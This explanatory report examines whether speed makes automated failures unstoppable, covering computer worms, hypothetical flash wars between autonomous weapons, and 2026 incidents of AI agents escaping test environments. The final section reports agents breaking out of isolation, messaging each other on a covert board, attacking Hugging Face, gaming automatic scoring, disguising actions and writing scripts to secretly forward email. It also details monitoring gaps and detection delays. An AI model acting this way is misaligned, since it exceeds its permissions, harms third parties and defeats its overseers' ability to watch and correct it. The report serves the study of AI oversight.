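Once Slammer was spreading, nobody could have stopped it by hand, so it is a good example of how speed can make a failure impossible to stop. But its victims could have protected themselves earlier, because Microsoft had released a patch for the faulty software in July 2002, about six months before the outbreak. Six months is some 26,000 times as long as the ten minutes Slammer needed to spread.

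The other two worms also attacked known flaws. Microsoft released the patch for Code Red's flaw on 26 June 2001, 23 days before the main outbreak. In March and April 2017, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, told organisations to install the patch against WannaCry. In each case the worm spread fast, but the longest delay was in installing the patch before the outbreak.

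Code Red also shows that people may not use extra time well during an outbreak. It spread over about 14 hours and infected almost five times as many machines as the faster Slammer worm, because more machines had the flaw it exploited. Administrators set up blocks on individual networks during the day, but these did not halt the worm, and most infected machines kept spreading it until the time it was programmed to stop.

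People did not react much faster once they had seen the danger. Between 24 July and 28 August, Moore, Shannon and claffy checked each day whether 10,000 of the previously infected machines had been patched. The news media had widely reported that Code Red was due to start spreading again on 1 August, but by then owners had patched only 32% of the machines. The share rose to 64% after the worm returned. Many owners may not have known that they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at the start of each working day and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers running a web server without their users' knowledge.

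Even this incomplete repair work slowed the worm, which gave people more time during the August outbreak. Staniford and colleagues reported that each infected machine initially found about 0.7 victims an hour in August, down from 1.8 in July. The average time to find one victim therefore rose from 33 minutes to 86. They inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems, which is more than the survey suggests.

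The NHS had a similar problem when WannaCry struck in 2017. NHS Digital also had no power to make trusts fix their computer security. It had inspected 88 of them before the attack, and none had passed. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether organisations followed its advice. Two official reviews warned the Department in July 2016 that a cyber attack could cut off access to patient records, but it did not publish its formal response until a year later, two months after the attack. NHS Digital said that every infected organisation could have protected itself with relatively simple steps.

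Speed still made a difference. An organisation that installs every update at once risks a faulty one crashing its computers, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. Some flaws also become known only when an attacker uses them, and then nobody has months to prepare. Fast spreading also makes less common software worth attacking. Before Slammer, security specialists thought that software running on fewer than about 20,000 machines was fairly safe from worms, because a worm searching at random would take so long to find them. Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many in under an hour.

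A slow worm is not necessarily easier to stop. Staniford and colleagues also worried about a worm that would spread gradually and hide in normal traffic between computers, and they estimated that it could reach ten million machines without attracting attention. Defenders would have far more time to respond than they had with Slammer, but they could use that time only if somebody noticed the worm.

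## Could automated weapons escalate a war before leaders can stop it?

A military that defends itself against an apparent attack can provoke a real one, whereas blocking a computer worm doesn't make it spread faster. If the other side's weapons also respond automatically, the fighting may grow before anyone in charge knows about it. A "flash war", named after the flash crash of 2010, is a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or escalate before leaders can intervene. Nobody has observed one, so the evidence consists of comparisons, near misses and older history.

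### How a flash war could start

Some weapons already choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had defences that a crew can switch to an automatic mode to shoot down incoming missiles faster than people could. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) calls these defences "automatic" because they repeat a few set actions within tight limits. It reserves "autonomous" for future weapons that would operate for long periods in unpredictable surroundings and attack people and vehicles as well as missiles.

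The argument that such weapons could start a war has five steps:

1. Two rivals station automated weapons near each other during a crisis and allow them to fire in self-defence.
2. Neither side knows the rules that the other has programmed.
3. One side's system detects an attack, perhaps wrongly, and responds.
4. The other side's system detects this response, which is real, and responds in turn.
5. The exchange grows before officers can find out how it began, and nobody has the authority to order both sides to stop.

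Militaries keep the rules governing their automated weapons secret. Scharre pointed out in 2016 that an enemy who can predict how a weapon will behave can exploit it, for example by tricking it into firing on its own side. But the secrecy also prevents a rival from knowing which moves would set the weapon off. Altmann and Sauer add that neither side can rehearse an encounter between the two sides' weapons, because that would require access to the enemy's systems.

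In one imagined crisis, two swarms face each other, each a large group of drones that coordinate their own movements. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. A swarm that waits for confirmation may lose its chance to fire, so its designers have a reason to let it react in a fraction of a second.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) quotes Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, who worries less about a single armed robot than about many linked ones. She gives the example of rival systems patrolling the border between India and Pakistan, each linked to other weapons and given some permission to escalate in self-defence. Commanders can tell soldiers on a tense border to defend themselves without starting a war. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people can act sensibly on such a vague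 instruction, but that he was not confident an AI system would.

### Two booksellers and a $23 million textbook

Two simple pricing programs have already escalated against each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. *Army of None* explains that once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because it didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill any order.

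The price therefore grew each day by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.270589, a loop gain of about 1.268. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 before someone noticed, then fell to $134.97. At 27% a day, the price would take about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak.

One of the two programs undercut its rival every day, but the price still soared because its growth depended on the product of the two rules. The same would be true of two automated weapons. If side A fires *a* shots for each shot it detects, and side B fires *b*, the loop gain is *a* × *b*. If A's designers choose a restrained value of 0.8 and B's value is 1.2, the gain is 0.96 and the exchange dies out. If B's value is instead 1.5, the gain is 1.2 and the exchange grows. A cannot predict which will happen without knowing B's rule.

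With a gain of 1.2, a single shot leads to more than 1,000 shots after 38 round trips. The table shows how long that takes in different settings, using invented round-trip times.

| Setting | One round trip | Time to exceed 1,000 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks between computer networks | 0.04 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Drones at close range | 20 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Missiles that fly for 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 25 hours |
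| Armies that respond the next day | 2 days | 76 days |

Speed determines whether anyone has time to interrupt the escalation, but it does not cause the escalation here, because the loop is equally unstable in every row. Speed could become a cause if designers removed checks to make the system react sooner, because a system with fewer checks will misclassify more harmless events as attacks.

Real weapons would not follow such a neat pattern. They run out of ammunition, which is one reason Scharre includes ammunition in a weapon's damage potential, and commanders may change the rules partway through. The model also treats all shots as equally harmful, but a single nuclear weapon would be catastrophic even if the exchange grew no further.

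### Does uncertainty make leaders more careful?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, took a more mixed view than Scharre or Altmann and Sauer in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to the abstract of his talk on the subject, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, autonomous weapons might affect whether deterrence holds because they may act faster and people may have less control over the weapons' choices in battle. Grauer (2020) writes in *Article Review 137* that Horowitz argued fast weapons could tempt a country to strike first, but that commanders who are unsure whether their own weapons will work, or how the enemy's will respond, may decide against it.

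Scharre treats the same uncertainty as a danger because it makes an accidental clash harder to predict. The two views are compatible, since uncertainty may restrain a leader who is still deciding whether to attack but can't stop a weapon already authorized to fire.

Altmann and Sauer are more worried than Horowitz about deliberate attacks. They argue that swarms would make striking first more attractive because they put no pilots at risk, may be cheap, and are hard to defend against when they approach from many directions. Swarms might also threaten nuclear submarines or the antennas and sensors that a nuclear force depends on. Even if such an attack were unlikely to disarm a rival, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. They accept that an exchange between swarms could happen only if both sides had similar weapons.

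### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

The flash crash shows that programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted. A military clash would differ in several ways, some of which make the danger worse.

| | Flash crash of 2010 | Clash between automated weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Outside authority | The exchange could halt trading for everybody | None |
| Undoing the harm | Exchanges cancelled the worst trades | Nobody can reverse a death |
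| Who could stop it | Many firms, each in charge of its own programs | Perhaps only two governments |
| Physical delay | Almost none | From milliseconds to half an hour or more |

The most serious difference between markets and war is that no authority can impose a pause on both sides of a war. The five-second pause in E-Mini futures worked partly because it applied to buyers and sellers alike. Bradford Tousley, who directed an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought automated trading was a good analogy for the side effects of complex military systems, but he told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". Two governments could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust the other to observe it during a crisis.

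Governments can't cancel a missile strike the way an exchange cancels a trade, but they can decide not to retaliate. Losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. *Army of None* lists several drones that militaries shot down without causing a wider conflict, including an American one over Syria in 2015 and one that Pakistan said was Indian. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and soon returned it after protests.

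Scharre suggests these cases ended quietly because nobody disputed whose airspace the drones had entered. He is more worried about places such as the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. After China flew a drone there in 2013, Japan said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China said it would treat an attack on its drones as an act of war. Neither government could ignore a shootdown there without weakening its claim.

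A clash between automated weapons may be easier to stop than a market crash because fewer parties are involved. When trading firms switched off their programs during the 2010 flash crash, buyers became even scarcer and prices kept falling. But if two weapons are only reacting to each other, either government can end the exchange by ordering its own weapon to stop. It must learn of the clash in time and accept the risk that the enemy's attack is deliberate.

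### Petrov's false alarm in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker outside Moscow that received the warnings. His orders were to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles before the American ones arrived.

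Petrov doubted the warning partly because the satellites behind it were new, and he knew that new technology often failed. He also thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, since a small one would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet arsenal. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. According to Scharre, Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

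It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that one could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Scharre (2016) is more cautious, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of five missiles. They might have noticed the same oddities he did, or they might have believed the warning, since relations with the United States were very tense and some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a surprise attack.

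The false alarm supports the concern about speed because Petrov needed time to make his checks. Altmann and Sauer note that double-checking also exposed other false warnings during and after the Cold War, including one that began when someone fed training tapes into a warning system by mistake. The people involved had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles and several hours to check a warning of bombers. If the supposed attack had been a few seconds away, Petrov would not have had time to telephone the radar operators.

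Time alone would not have been enough if Petrov had assumed that the computer was right, because he could have spent it all preparing to retaliate. Horowitz worries that a future officer might make the same assumption because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Petrov's suspicion of new equipment protected him from this bias, but the same suspicion could lead an officer to dismiss a real warning.

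Engineers could automate one of Petrov's checks by requiring radar to confirm what the satellites report, but his reasoning about American strategy is harder to program in advance. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a language model might do better, because developers can train it to be cautious and it can discuss why a country would launch only five missiles. Her objection to Scharre's point about fixed rules is reasonable, but discussing the problem is easier than judging a real alarm. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train any AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from.

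### Missiles still take time to arrive

Tousley liked the comparison with markets but wasn't worried about a flash war. He said even a hypersonic weapon needs 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, however quickly a computer decides to launch it. Ships and aircraft are slower still. A program can fill a market with orders in the time it takes a missile to leave its launcher, so people should have far more time to interrupt a military exchange than a market crash.

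This is a good argument against the idea that a world war could be over in seconds. It is weaker for weapons already close to each other, as ships and drones often are in disputed waters. Altmann and Sauer estimate that commanders would need a few minutes to think, on top of communication delays of up to a few seconds. At close range, the side that waits that long may lose its weapons.

Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where, he said, a bad event can happen in milliseconds. *Flash Wars*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also points out that cyberspace lacks physical limits. The Slammer worm had already shown that software can spread across the internet before anyone can block it. But a government that loses its computer networks to a cyber attack can still take days to decide on a military response, provided it hasn't set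 its weapons to respond automatically.

A missile's flight time slows the exchange, but it also sets a deadline for the people under threat. If a government fears that incoming missiles will destroy its own on the ground, it has to decide whether to launch before they land. Its leaders then have only the 20 minutes of flight time to detect the attack, check the warning and decide. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that autonomous systems could give leaders more time in a crisis if militaries use them properly. For example, if a computer recognised a launch five minutes sooner, leaders would have five more minutes to question the warning.

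### Would leaders give up control?

A flash war also requires governments to authorise machines to fire. Horowitz doubts that they would do so where it matters most. Leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, and militaries want weapons that work and that they can control. Nuclear powers have built elaborate procedures to prevent an unauthorised launch. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a person in the loop for every action critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

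Most accounts of Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system, suggest that a frightened government may be willing to give up some control. The system was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. If it detected a nuclear attack and the military leadership did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz argues that governments are more likely to take such risks if they doubt their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. He suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States for this reason.

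For conventional weapons, the pressure to give up control comes from competition. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. But he admitted that it might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre recalled Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made faster but worse decisions. Each side might automate only because it expected the other to.

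A fast conventional war could also affect nuclear decisions, even if people control every nuclear weapon. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. Suppose two fleets of drones destroy each other in ten minutes. The losing government may then fear that the enemy will attack its headquarters or missile bases next.

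Such a government might prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders launch without further orders. Either step would leave less time to discover a false alarm like Petrov's. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly, so a sudden defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He sees more risk in countries that use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on one could disable the other.

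A single fast clash between automated weapons could lead to nuclear war if it made a leader feel short of time. This is more plausible than a nuclear exchange that machines conduct from start to finish. The leader would still have full authority to do nothing, so the harm would depend on human judgement as well as on the speed of the weapons.

### The slow escalation of 1914

Europe went to war in 1914 without computers. The first declaration of war came a month after a gunman killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June.

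| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II orders the whole Russian army to mobilise, then cancels the order |
| 30 July | He orders it again |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

The leaders had days to send telegrams, meet their advisers and change their minds. The Tsar even stopped his army for a night. This suggests that having enough time does not ensure that people will avoid a disaster. Several governments were willing to risk war over aims they cared about, and slower armies would not have removed those aims. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* similarly notes that conflicts in general seldom have a single simple cause.

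The crisis also resembles a flash war in some respects. Mobilising an army can be a precaution, but to a neighbour it looks like preparation for an attack. Generals feared that whichever side mobilised first would have an advantage, so each government felt short of time even though it had days. On 1 August the German emperor wanted to send his whole army east against Russia and leave France alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise a new plan for so many men.

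Moltke's railway timetables resembled a program that nobody can rewrite during a crisis. The emperor had the authority to change the plan, but Moltke told him that he had no usable alternative. Faster machines would make this problem worse if they left less time to prepare another option. But a government that had prepared several plans in advance would be better off however fast its systems were.

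### What history and simulations can test

Sceptics can fairly point out that people have long predicted this kind of war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". It says that autonomous weapons have featured in military forecasts for more than 50 years, while real armed forces have come to depend more on information systems and have found coordination harder. Scharre also expects large-scale machine warfare to be several decades away, so he and the paper disagree more about where the trend leads than about the present.

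The absence of a flash war so far is only weak evidence that one could not happen. Automatic ship defences have existed for decades, but militaries have rarely used their automatic modes in combat. The tens of thousands of drones that Scharre described on the front lines in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled and did not coordinate with one another. Rival swarms with permission to fire have not yet faced each other in a crisis, so there is no record of how often such encounters end safely.

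Historians can study earlier technologies instead. Grauer describes work by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge on new nuclear, targeting and command technologies during the Cold War. She found that they seldom created a reason to escalate on their own, but could speed up an escalation that had political or military causes. Of the three claims about speed, her finding supports the claim that speed makes failures worse more than the claim that it causes them. None of the technologies she studied could fire without a human decision, so her finding may not hold for weapons that can.

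Altmann and Sauer cite war games which suggested that governments are readier to use force when they can send unmanned weapons. In a war game, researchers can give similar players different weapons and compare what they do, which history rarely allows. But the designers decide how fast the weapons react and what the players know, and those choices may produce the escalation that the game is meant to test. The players also know that nobody will die. Planners can therefore use a game to find a route to war they had overlooked, but not to estimate how likely it is.

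Simulated crises in which language models play the leaders have the same limits. Each simulation shows how a particular model responds to particular instructions, and later models may behave differently, so the results can soon be out of date. These simulations also test the quality of a model's decisions more than their speed, because the simulated countries normally wait for each other's moves. A model that escalates under these conditions would be dangerous even if it took a week to make each decision.

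### US policy and the UN talks

American officers often say that a person will stay in the loop when a weapon uses force, but Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, says that this is not official policy. The 2012 policy, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A commander can meet this standard by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each target.

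Military policy requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. It exempts some defences that an operator supervises, including those that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The policy therefore allows automatic fire in the situations where people have the least time to correct a mistake. These defences fire mainly at incoming weapons and other equipment, however, which limits the harm.

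In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Neither agreement stops two countries from stationing automated conventional weapons close to each other.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. By then, 19 governments wanted a ban. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Its current mandate is to settle the elements of a possible agreement, binding or not, in time for the convention's review conference in late 2026. The talks have not yet produced a treaty.

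Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They admit that inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and an operator could switch between the two modes in software. They propose that each weapon carry a secure recorder, so that a suspected country could show afterwards that a person had been in control. This might discourage cheating, but investigators would get the records only after a clash was over.

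According to Rodriguez's summary of their interview, Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic and prefers safeguards that can interrupt an exchange. He finds the idea of a speed limit for war appealing but doesn't know how governments could apply one. Horowitz suggests an agreement between countries to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, modelled on the Cold War arrangement for incidents at sea. If each side knew more about how the other's weapons behaved, it could avoid some of the moves that would make them fire. Governments would still be reluctant to reveal the exact rules their weapons follow, because an enemy could use those rules to defeat them.

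## Have AI agents already outrun their supervisors?

AI agents have already broken into computer systems that their developers did not intend them to access, whereas rival automated weapons have yet to face each other in a crisis. The break-ins have dates, so we can check whether the agents acted too fast for anyone to stop them or whether nobody was watching.

An AI agent works in a loop. Its language model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a command. Software carries out the command, for example in a web browser, and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops the agent. Each pass often takes several seconds, which is slow enough that a person could follow much of what a single agent does.

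### Too many agents to watch

Companies usually run more than one agent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. With that many agents, people cannot check every action, even if each agent works slowly enough for a person to follow.

Suppose each of 30,000 agents takes one action a minute, and a reviewer needs 15 seconds to check an action. One reviewer can keep up with four agents, so the company would need 7,500 reviewers on duty at all times.

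In practice a company would use software to pick out suspicious actions. If the software wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it produces 30 false alarms a minute, and the company needs eight people just to dismiss them. At one in 10,000, a single reviewer can keep up, but software that flags so few actions may also miss more real problems.

In the damage formula, extra agents raise the rate of harm, just as extra copies of the faulty refund program did. They can also lengthen the response time, because a real warning is harder to find among thousands of others. Slowing every agent down would help with both, but doubling the number of agents would cancel the benefit of halving their speed.

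### The incidents of 2026

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

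Two more cases became public in November. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on a report by BleepingComputer, describes how about 40 agents run by the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote but never ran scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

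| Incident | First unauthorised action | Detection by the developer | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11 July for the break-in itself | 19 July, traced to Hugging Face on 20 July | From 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September to the government, late September to the public |
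| Claude models in three organisations | April for the earliest, others unknown | 23–24 July | 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its tests | 27 July to two of the organisations, 30 July to the public |
| Agents on Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 November |
| OpenAI agent's email scripts | A few weeks before 18 November | Unknown | Unknown, but the scripts never ran | 18 November |

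In the first three cases, the developer took eight days, up to 55 days, and between 84 and 113 days to notice. The last range is wide because Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest incident.

A wider count by the security company Manifold gives a similar impression. It lists 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure. Manifold has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI security. The 70-day figure also overstates the response time, since a company may stop an agent long before disclosing the incident.

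### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first put an unsanctioned file on an internal software service on 20 April. From mid-May, agents in separate tests used such files to leave each other messages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

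On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders correctly traced the activity to the security test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the service failed under the agents' heavy use. Responders then found the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it. The incident response leaders still didn't realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet early the next day.

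Machine speed does not explain this sequence. The alert of 27 June came about a day after the agents gained administrator access and two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. As at Knight Capital, people noticed the problem fairly quickly but misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasise the missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

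When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, after its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind.

### What the agents were doing in July

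*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine its records on its premises, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

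OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them used a new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the software they had to attack could not be exploited in the way the test specified. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face believed that the agents had come to steal the answers, according to the company's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

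Seventy thousand messages in about five days is roughly ten a minute. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 200 hours to read them all. But two people on duty at all times could have kept up with the average flow, if anyone had known that the message board mattered.

The agents' full records were much harder to check. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. Those passages could have misled even an investigator with unlimited time.

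The attack was also slow compared with earlier automated failures. Hugging Face, in a passage quoted by Schneier, counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from 9 July. That averages fewer than three a minute, whereas Knight Capital's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. The count leaves out actions that Hugging Face could not recover, and the attack may have been faster than the average at times.

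### Could OpenAI have stopped the attack in time?

OpenAI's later response gives a rough idea of how quickly a team could have stopped the agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside the company's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

The table applies that delay to the break-in at Hugging Face, counting from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when one of the company's servers first returned confidential data to an agent. The times come from OpenAI.

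| Time since the first leak | What the agents had done | Within 5 hours 34 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Shared working Hugging Face credentials with one another | Yes |
| 11.5 hours | Run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | No |
| About 19 hours | Gained administrator-level access to a group of servers | No |
| Within 37 hours | Copied a large private dataset | No |
| 44 hours | Copied source code | No |

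If an alarm had sounded at the first leak, OpenAI would have prevented most of the harm even by responding no faster than it later did. The agents would still have shared the credentials, but Hugging Face could have revoked them.

It is optimistic to assume that the alarm would sound at the very first leak. If the alarm had sounded only when the agents ran their first commands, the same delay would have ended after about 17 hours. By then the agents would have collected more credentials, including one for Hugging Face's private network, but would not have gained administrator-level access. People therefore had time to limit the damage, but not to prevent all of it.

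OpenAI began stopping the tests more than eight days after the first leak. Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and an AI-assisted monitoring system detected the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

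### Breaches that nobody noticed at the time

In the Medicare case, OpenAI missed the breach when it happened and then took weeks to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and messages the Australian government released in November. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

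That email went to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not deal with it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message. OpenAI says its agent did not reach any personal health records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anybody, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. The agent's speed may have mattered during the breach, but people caused the weeks of delay that followed.

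Anthropic's case is an even clearer example of a lack of monitoring. A misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing firm, Irregular, left machines connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, so they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Neither company noticed until Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

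Anthropic started that check on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. The check eventually covered 141,006 test runs, which would take one person more than a year of full-time work at one minute each. Even so, Anthropic found the problem within two days of looking for it, after missing it for about three months. The two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

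The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One continued its attack after recognising a real company's systems. Another suspected it was on the open internet but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped by itself once the evidence was clear. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful pattern but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. A model that reliably stopped would need less supervision, but one example is too little evidence to count on that.

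OpenAI's experience since the summer also suggests that observation matters more than agent speed. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Australian government had waited 84 days for a warning in the Medicare case.

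Nothing suggests the agents had slowed in the meantime. But the company was under heavy public pressure by then, and part of the improvement came from its decision to tell people sooner. Its account of the New South Wales case has not had the same independent scrutiny as the events in July.

### Why speed may still matter

Speed may still have done harm despite the long delays. Agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to Mandiant, firms typically take two weeks to notice an intruder, so most would discover such an attack long after it had finished.

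The response on 19 July also shows agents staying ahead of people who already had a warning. About four hours after the alert, agents took control of an underlying machine in OpenAI's systems. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That is a reasonable response time by human standards, but an agent had finished the task the test had assigned three minutes earlier.

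In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the roughly one hour before an automatic security check removed it. A person might not have reacted fast enough to protect all fifteen. But before the model could publish anything, it had spent part of the run trying to get an email address, a phone number and money, so a person watching the run would have had plenty of warning.

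The strongest claim about speed concerns agents that someone deliberately used to attack a company. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026) summarises a television interview in which the security consultant David Kennedy said that agents broke into a client's systems, stole data and locked its files within 14 minutes. He said staff noticed only after about four and a half hours. If this is accurate, even staff who were watching would have had little chance to intervene. But nobody has verified his account, and he didn't name the company. The agents' operators presumably kept control of them, since the attack did what they wanted.

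Nobody was watching, possibly because there was too much to watch. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents cannot assign a person to each, so the lack of observation may be a result of volume rather than a separate explanation. This fits the Medicare case, where the breach was one event among billions of runs. It fits the warnings at OpenAI less well, because people investigated the alert of 27 June and decided to let the test continue.

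Those people may have relied on an outdated idea of what agents could do. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident, and that responding took several specialist teams. If so, the problem resembles the pacing problem in law, because the agents' capabilities changed faster than the company's procedures. Staff could then have reached the wrong decision even with days to consider a single alert.

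The public record may be biased too. A very fast breach that left few traces may never be found, and companies may say little about agents they caught and stopped within minutes. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how companies failed than of how often fast agents escape supervision.

### Noticing an agent is not enough

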